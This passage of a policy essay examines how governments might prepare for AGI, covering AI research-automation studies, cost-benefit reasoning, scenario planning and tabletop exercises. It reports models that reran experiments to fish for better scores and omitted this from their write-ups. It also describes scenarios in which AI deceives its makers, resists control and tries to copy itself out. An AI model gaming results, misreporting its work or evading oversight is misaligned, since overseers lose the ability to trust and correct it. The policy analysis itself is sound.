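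The sceptics have better evidence from AI research. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) summarised an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model learns from its own past mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It cut them off from the internet and gave each 3,000 hours on specialised chips.

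On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. This fell to 15% after Epoch corrected for the method slowing training and excluded improvements that came from luck. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human paper in training, scored highest of the models but did not match the human method. Owen and Bye nevertheless call recent progress "exceptionally fast".

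Kapoor and Narayanan took part in another test, which they describe in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Agents had six days to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The human authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that each agent had $3,000 to spend on AI models and used less than half of it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers, that two papers are a tiny sample, and that they themselves are known sceptics of self-improving AI.

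A larger study found a similar weakness. Over 12 weeks, 936 AI agents each wrote one study, mostly about AI. In a blind comparison with human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*. But 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers.

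AI does much better when a computer can score the answer. Anthropic set nine copies of Claude to work on how a weak AI model can best train a stronger one. On a scale where 1 means the stronger model reaches its full ability, two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days, and the copies scored 0.97 after five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method then made no significant difference to one of Anthropic's commercial models.

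Even very fast machines can be held back by the parts of research they can't do. Suppose AI made half of the work 100 times as fast and did not help with the rest. The overall speed-up would be

1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 2

If AI could do nine-tenths of the work at that speed, research would go about nine times as fast. Kapoor and Narayanan use this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to argue against an explosion. But even a doubling is a lot for governments to keep up with, and METR estimated about that much at Anthropic. AI can evidently speed up research a great deal before its ideas are as good as a human scientist's.

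People inside the companies disagree about how long humans will keep that advantage. Infobae reports that some OpenAI researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce slop. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for much longer. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's newest model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model.

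The sceptics have therefore been largely right about economic effects and original research by AI, but they look too cautious about mathematics and the pace of AI development. Their correct predictions are a good reason to doubt that AGI has arrived, but a weaker reason to expect little change for several decades.

### The insurance argument

People who favour preparation often reply that governments don't have to expect AGI soon, just as homeowners don't have to expect a fire. Preparation is worth its cost C if

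p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a disaster, L the loss it would cause and r the share of that loss that preparation would avert. Take a loss of $30 trillion, roughly the annual output of the United States. If the chance is 5% and preparation would avert a tenth of the loss, governments should be willing to spend up to

0.05 × 0.10 × $30 trillion = $150 billion

The comparison with insurance is slightly misleading, because the money would not compensate anyone afterwards. It would work more like a smoke alarm.

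Narayanan and Kapoor reject the use of p. A July 2024 essay listed in their *At a glance* describes AI existential risk probabilities in its title as "too unreliable to inform policy". An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from millions of past policies, but no comparable record exists for AGI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

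The uncertainty matters less for cheap measures than for expensive ones:

| Chance of disaster | Share of loss averted | Spending justified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $150 billion |
| 0.1% | 10% | $3 billion |
| 0.1% | 1% | $300 million |
| 0.001% | 1% | $3 million |

The US government's testing centre costs about $10 million a year. Someone who thought the chance of disaster was only one in a thousand, and that the centre would avert 1% of the loss, could still justify spending thirty times that amount, but not $150 billion. The calculation doesn't show that AI is the best use of the money, since vaccines or flood defences might prevent more harm per dollar.

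The more serious objection concerns r, because preparation can add risk. Suppose Marovia considers moving all its advanced AI into one guarded state laboratory. There is a 60% chance that this averts a tenth of the expected loss. There is also a 40% chance that a thief or a future dictator takes over the laboratory, which raises the expected loss by 15%. On average, r is

0.6 × 10% − 0.4 × 15% = 0

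and the laboratory is worthless however likely the disaster is. Governments can therefore waste a lot of time arguing about p when they should be asking whether a measure might backfire.

### What could both sides support?

Some measures cost little, are unlikely to backfire, and would be useful whether or not AGI came soon:

| Measure | If AGI comes soon | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Officials learn early that agents are evading control | Officials learn which ordinary products are failing |
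| Testing capacity | Governments can check companies' claims about their strongest models | Governments buy better software |
| Protecting hospitals and power grids | A rogue system does less damage | Ordinary criminals do less damage |
| Checks on orders for synthetic DNA | It is harder to make a virus designed with AI | It is harder to make one from a textbook |

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with members of the *AI 2027* group in the magazine *Asterisk*. The two sides agreed that companies should be more transparent, that governments need the capacity to follow AI development, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor also accepted that if a strong form of AGI arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology.

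In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the US federal government had taken no concrete steps even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They blame a political system that gives people too many chances to block a decision. Resilience is even harder to achieve, because it needs money from legislators and work from thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order.

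The two sides disagree about whether to license frontier models, stop companies from releasing models openly, impose waiting periods between generations, or ban superintelligence. People who fear losing control of AI consider open release reckless because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting models leaves schools and small hospitals without the tools to defend themselves.

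The underlying disagreement is about whether society would get a second chance after a serious AI failure. In 2000 a 15-year-old in Canada knocked Yahoo, Amazon and eBay offline, and companies responded by strengthening their defences. Resilience works well against failures like that, but it would not be enough if people could not recover from the first serious one. Neither camp can prove whether AI could cause such a failure.

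A government that finds the sceptics more convincing can still decide in advance what would change its mind. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its experiment. Ministers could commit to reviewing their policy if a model, unaided, matches a recent human discovery it had no access to.

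## Which methods help officials think about it, and do they work?

Officials can think seriously about AGI without first deciding whether the sceptics are right. They can write scenarios, act out a crisis in a tabletop exercise, read a detailed story about the future or attend a briefing. These methods seem to change what people think about, but there is much less evidence that they change what governments do.

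### Britain's five futures

In June 2026, the British Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, one of the most thorough official attempts to think through AI's future. It describes five possible versions of 2030. Officials from 13 departments and agencies contributed to the workshops behind it, and the outside advisers included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

The office started from six "critical uncertainties", things that will matter a great deal but that nobody can predict well. Capability is how good the best systems become, and distribution is how many companies and countries can build or use them. Security covers whether AI stays under control and how much criminals and hostile states gain from it. Adoption is how widely people use AI and how much they let it do on its own. Labour displacement is whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and global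 cooperation is how much governments work together.

Each uncertainty gets a score from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 5 mark the extremes the office thought plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
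| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution, for example, where the main text gives it a 3.

The capability column has only three values because the scenarios follow three trajectories for AI progress. By 2030, AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks if progress slows, matches most humans at most of these tasks if progress continues, and outperforms experts at virtually all of them if progress takes off.

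The most instructive comparison is between two scenarios with equally capable AI, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. In Augmented Growth, companies keep people involved in most tasks and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and only half the workers who lose their jobs to AI find new ones. A minister who considers only how capable AI will be therefore misses much of what will determine whether people have jobs.

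The slowest trajectory, Slow Burn, already looks doubtful. In it, AI systems in 2030 are still poor at producing new insights, and the longest software tasks they complete would take a person days. Five months after publication, METR's time horizon had reached about a working week, and AI had solved several long-standing open problems in mathematics. Slow Burn may still be right about reliability and how cautiously people use AI.

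### Inside "Take-Off"

Take-Off is the scenario closest to superintelligence. From 2029 the leading systems outperform expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, largely because AI does the research that improves AI. The top American companies have merged into a partnership with the US government. Britain and a few other allies get limited access to the best systems several months after the US government does, and the public waits several months more. China is close behind and has nationalised its AI industry.

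During training, the leading system picked up goals that its developers never noticed, including resisting control and gaining influence. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server. But each incident looks isolated, each repair appears to work, and nobody wants to lose the race, so people keep giving the system control of critical systems. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom while unemployment rises above recession levels. People still have the final say on major decisions, but they almost always approve the system's recommendations, which they struggle to understand.

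Readers learn far more about jobs and export controls than about the AI system at the centre of the story. The narrative for 2030 stops before the system causes the most harm, and a short outlook to 2040 mentions sabotage of infrastructure and, in the most extreme case, an existential threat. This restraint is sensible, since nobody can predict what a superintelligence would plan. Officials can still learn from the leaked memo by asking what evidence would have persuaded ministers to stop using the system, and who would have had the authority to switch it off.

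### What the scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science deliberately gave no likelihoods for its scenarios and assumed no action by the British government. If the scenarios already contained a policy, officials could not use them to test that policy.

Suppose Marovia's education ministry wants to spend ten years training 20,000 young people as accountants and programmers. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, accountancy and software engineering are among the fields that lose most junior jobs. In Open Frontier, technology and finance companies lay off junior staff, and in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, entry-level recruitment collapses in many sectors. Only in Augmented Growth do the trainees have much hope of work, mainly overseeing AI. The ministry can see that the plan is poor without knowing which scenario will happen.

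Leaving out likelihoods works less well when a measure is expensive and helps in only one scenario. A finance ministry deciding whether to spend £5 billion on preparing for Take-Off needs at least a rough idea of how likely that scenario is. METR's November assessment of Anthropic provided new data that made a slowdown before 2030 look less likely, so the office goes too far when it argues that collecting more data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

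GO-Science's first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), shows how quickly such work can become outdated. Staff drew it up for the Bletchley summit of November 2023, and the government published it in April 2025. It used five uncertainties, one of which, adoption, included job losses. Taking only the two extremes of each gave 32 combinations. The team discarded those that made no sense, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13.

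The biggest change since then concerns control. Take-Off scores 1 out of 5 for safety, while the most similar scenario in the first set, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", scored 4. The office also dropped the title "AI Disappoints" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively. It had avoided largely favourable scenarios in the first set, but this time it added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. Members of the public who discussed the first set had found the risks easier to imagine than the benefits.

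### Acting out a crisis

A tabletop exercise makes participants recommend something before the session ends, while readers of a written scenario can put off a decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which last two hours and require no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, argue about the options and agree on advice for the president. The crisis then develops, usually for the worse, and they repeat the process. Notetakers record what the players disagreed about and which powers or plans they wished they had.

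*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots". The scenario opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American AI company claims to have reached AGI and asks the US government for support.

Players often recommended investing in AI and relaxing energy regulations, and some saw a case for giving companies access to classified data. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to hinder its programme or speed up America's, while those most worried about threats to humanity would have given up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

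Players struggled most to judge whether the company's claim was true, whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, and how much time they had. Their answers depended on how they defined AGI, and those answers could help push a president towards a confrontation with a nuclear power. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

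Players of "Two Moonshots" spend two hours imagining that China is racing to build AGI, although the Chinese state seems to be aiming mainly for wide use of AI. They can doubt the game's intelligence reports, but they may still leave thinking such a race is more likely than the evidence suggests.

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" scenario was closer to what later happened, when AI agents under test broke into real computer systems, though they did far less damage than in the scenario. Players first face a cyberattack that kills 26 people in Los Angeles, then learn that AI agents nobody controls are responsible. If China had launched the attack, players wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If the agents were acting alone, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. The United States could hardly do both. Players also said the United States had no plan for finding compromised systems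 and shutting them down. RAND ran the exercise four times, starting in spring 2025, more than a year before the real break-ins.

Smith and colleagues count 50 participants in those four runs, of whom only 17 were current or former government officials or staff. The rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND has since expanded the programme. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a virus designed by AI, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

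### Canada includes superintelligence

On 26 March 2025 about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day scenario workshop. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, organised it with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers into 30 futures, and selected five of them.

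Unlike the British office, they favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments had neglected these. They did not include a separate scenario for AGI, reasoning that a company with one human-level system could run many fast copies and soon reach superintelligence. Superintelligence exists by 2030 in three of their five futures. Rival powers control it in one, a single country or company controls it in another, and in the third nobody controls it and it destroys or disempowers humanity.

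Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unrealistic that people could control a superintelligence by 2030. They included scenarios in which people do, because some companies and policymakers are counting on it. This is a good use of scenarios, since an official who hopes for a controllable superintelligence still has to explain how to stop whoever controls it from becoming a tyrant.

They also separate "no regrets" policies that help in most futures, such as monitoring AI incidents, from "necessary bets" that matter mainly in one, such as emergency "kill switches" for a rogue superintelligence. Governments usually put off the bets until they need them. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that AI could move too fast for that, so governments may have to start on both kinds of policy at once.

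Their main finding is that governments must prepare for every scenario, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. It is hard to tell how far the participants reached this conclusion themselves, because the organisers had given them a background paper in advance that set out the scenarios. Even participants who discussed a future in which AI progress stalls were alarmed, because they expected the spread of existing AI to transform national security by itself.

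### Stories with dates

*AI 2027* is much more specific than the official scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as Chinese spies steal one of its models and its AI learns to do AI research. When evidence emerges that the newest model is deceiving its makers, a committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company races on and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other it slows down and a handful of people end up with enormous power.

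The same group, AI Futures Project, published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of soon after 2030. The group recommends the agreement and predicts the effects that would follow from it. Even in this slower future, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

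Writing a policy proposal out as a story with dates exposes gaps that are easy to miss when the proposal is general. For example, anyone who turns "Countries should inspect each other's data centres" into a story has to work out what happens when inspectors find a locked room and the host government stalls for three weeks. AI Futures Project calls this test "scenario scrutiny" and thinks most AI policy proposals fail it. Like MacAskill and Moorhouse's exercise of compressing a century into a decade, a dated story also gives readers a sense of how little time officials might have.

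Imagining an event in detail can even change behaviour. In a small study published in 1982 by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, researchers visited homes in Tempe, Arizona. They told some residents about the benefits of cable television and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. Later, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second subscribed. Imagining the product would presumably have raised subscriptions just as much if the product had been bad.

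### Why detail persuades

Adding detail to a story can only make it less likely. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

People often think a more detailed story is more likely, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The typical answers, published in 1983, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

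The estimate for both events together should have been no higher than the estimate for the suspension of relations alone, because every future that contains both also contains the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. Later experiments found that people make the mistake less often when they estimate how many cases out of 100 would turn out a certain way.

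The effect matters more for long stories. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and an official thinks each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is

0.8^10 ≈ 11%

Yet each step may seem so reasonable that the official finishes the story thinking it will probably come true. *AI 2040* arrives at its prediction that 8% of Americans will have paid work through a series of such steps.

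One weak step in *AI 2027* doesn't rule out the whole danger. Even if Chinese spies never steal a model, people could lose control of AI in many other ways, and the chance of losing control is the total across all of them. The scenario's general warning is therefore more credible than its plot. *AI 2027* has also had some success as a forecast. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) credits it with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026, though the blog that published this belongs to one of the scenario's co-authors.

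A story can also reach a powerful reader without persuading him of its intended message. Vice President Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in May 2025 whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance worried that China would not pause too. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan that does not mention AGI.

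### Briefing legislators

Many legislators will never read a long scenario, so some campaigners meet them instead. ControlAI, which drafted Alex Sobel's bill to prohibit superintelligence, published an account of its meetings in May 2025. By then, Leticia García Martínez, who worked for the group, had briefed more than 70 members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures in about half a year. She estimated that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools such as ChatGPT.

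By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, a large number for a small organisation. Among them, Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt questioned ministers about superintelligence, and Sobel introduced his bill.

But ControlAI is a campaign group describing its own success. Legislators who agree to a meeting about AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation, and the account doesn't compare them with similar legislators who weren't briefed. A one-sided briefing can also leave a legislator more confident than their knowledge justifies, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have briefed the same 70 people very differently.

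### Do any of these methods change decisions?

The Government Office for Science says departments have used its scenarios widely. Its main example is the health department, which chose the three scenarios with the most capable AI, extended them further into the future, and interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI specialists about them. Officials there clearly took advanced AI seriously, but the published case study covers how they adapted the scenarios and doesn't mention any budget, contract or policy that changed as a result.

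The evidence from games has the same weakness. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from four years and 43 runs of "Intelligence Rising", a game about the future of AI. Their evidence that players learned something comes from the people who ran the game. Girven, writing for RAND about its first 52 runs, says the runs show how people reason under uncertainty, but he does not report whether any player's agency later acted differently.

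Businesses have used scenarios for much longer, but their most famous success is less impressive than it sounds. In 1972 Pierre Wack's team at the oil company Shell showed managers a future in which oil-producing countries forced prices up sharply, which happened about a year later. Admirers credit the scenarios with Shell's quick response to the crisis, but Wack himself wrote in 1985 that no more than a third of the company's main decision centres had really been acting on them before it began.

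Experiments with scenarios give mixed results. In a 2013 study of management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that working through scenarios made people less easily swayed by how a problem was worded. But when Philip Tetlock asked experts to consider detailed scenarios for Canada and Japan, they came to find so many outcomes plausible that the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

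Rehearsing a disaster doesn't ensure that anyone will prepare for it. In October 2016 about 950 people from across British public services took part in Exercise Cygnus, a simulated influenza pandemic. The organisers concluded that Britain was not ready for a severe pandemic and made 22 recommendations. By June 2020, with Covid-19 already in the country, officials had fully carried out only eight of them.

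An American exercise called Dark Winter looks more successful. In June 2001 former senior officials acted out a smallpox attack and quickly ran short of vaccine. By the end of that year the government had ordered enough for every American. But the 11 September attacks and a series of letters containing anthrax came in between. Officials may have learned what to buy from the exercise but become willing to pay for it because of the attacks.

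The same may be true of AI. Andy Burnham cited a letter from the AI Security Institute when he announced new funding and a Cabinet committee, which is the clearest recent case of a warning followed by a decision. The letter came from the government's own experts, who had tested the models. It also reached him after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, so nobody can tell how much the letter alone influenced his decision.

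### What would a fair test look like?

The Government Office for Science has offered to help departments use its scenarios. If more teams asked for workshops than its staff could serve, it could test the workshops by drawing lots to decide which teams went first. Teams still waiting would get an ordinary briefing paper on AI, so that the test measured the effect of the workshop rather than the effect of receiving any attention at all.

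A year later, reviewers who did not know which teams had attended would check whether each team had made decisions that the office had listed in advance, such as naming an official to lead in an AI emergency, changing a contract or moving money. Participants' opinions of how useful the day was would not count, because people often enjoy workshops that don't change what they do.

The test would have to be fairly large. If one team in ten would act without a workshop and four in ten would act after one, the office would need about 30 to 40 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Britain has too few ministerial departments for that, but plenty of policy teams, regulators and local councils.

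Because a frightening story could push officials into bad decisions, the reviewers should judge the teams' plans against a crisis the workshop had not covered, as well as counting decisions. They could hold an unannounced drill, as capability-based planning would suggest, and time how long each team took to find someone with the power to act. Participants could also give probabilities for AI developments over the next year. If those who had attended made worse forecasts than those still waiting to attend, the workshop would have made the future more vivid without improving officials' judgment of it.
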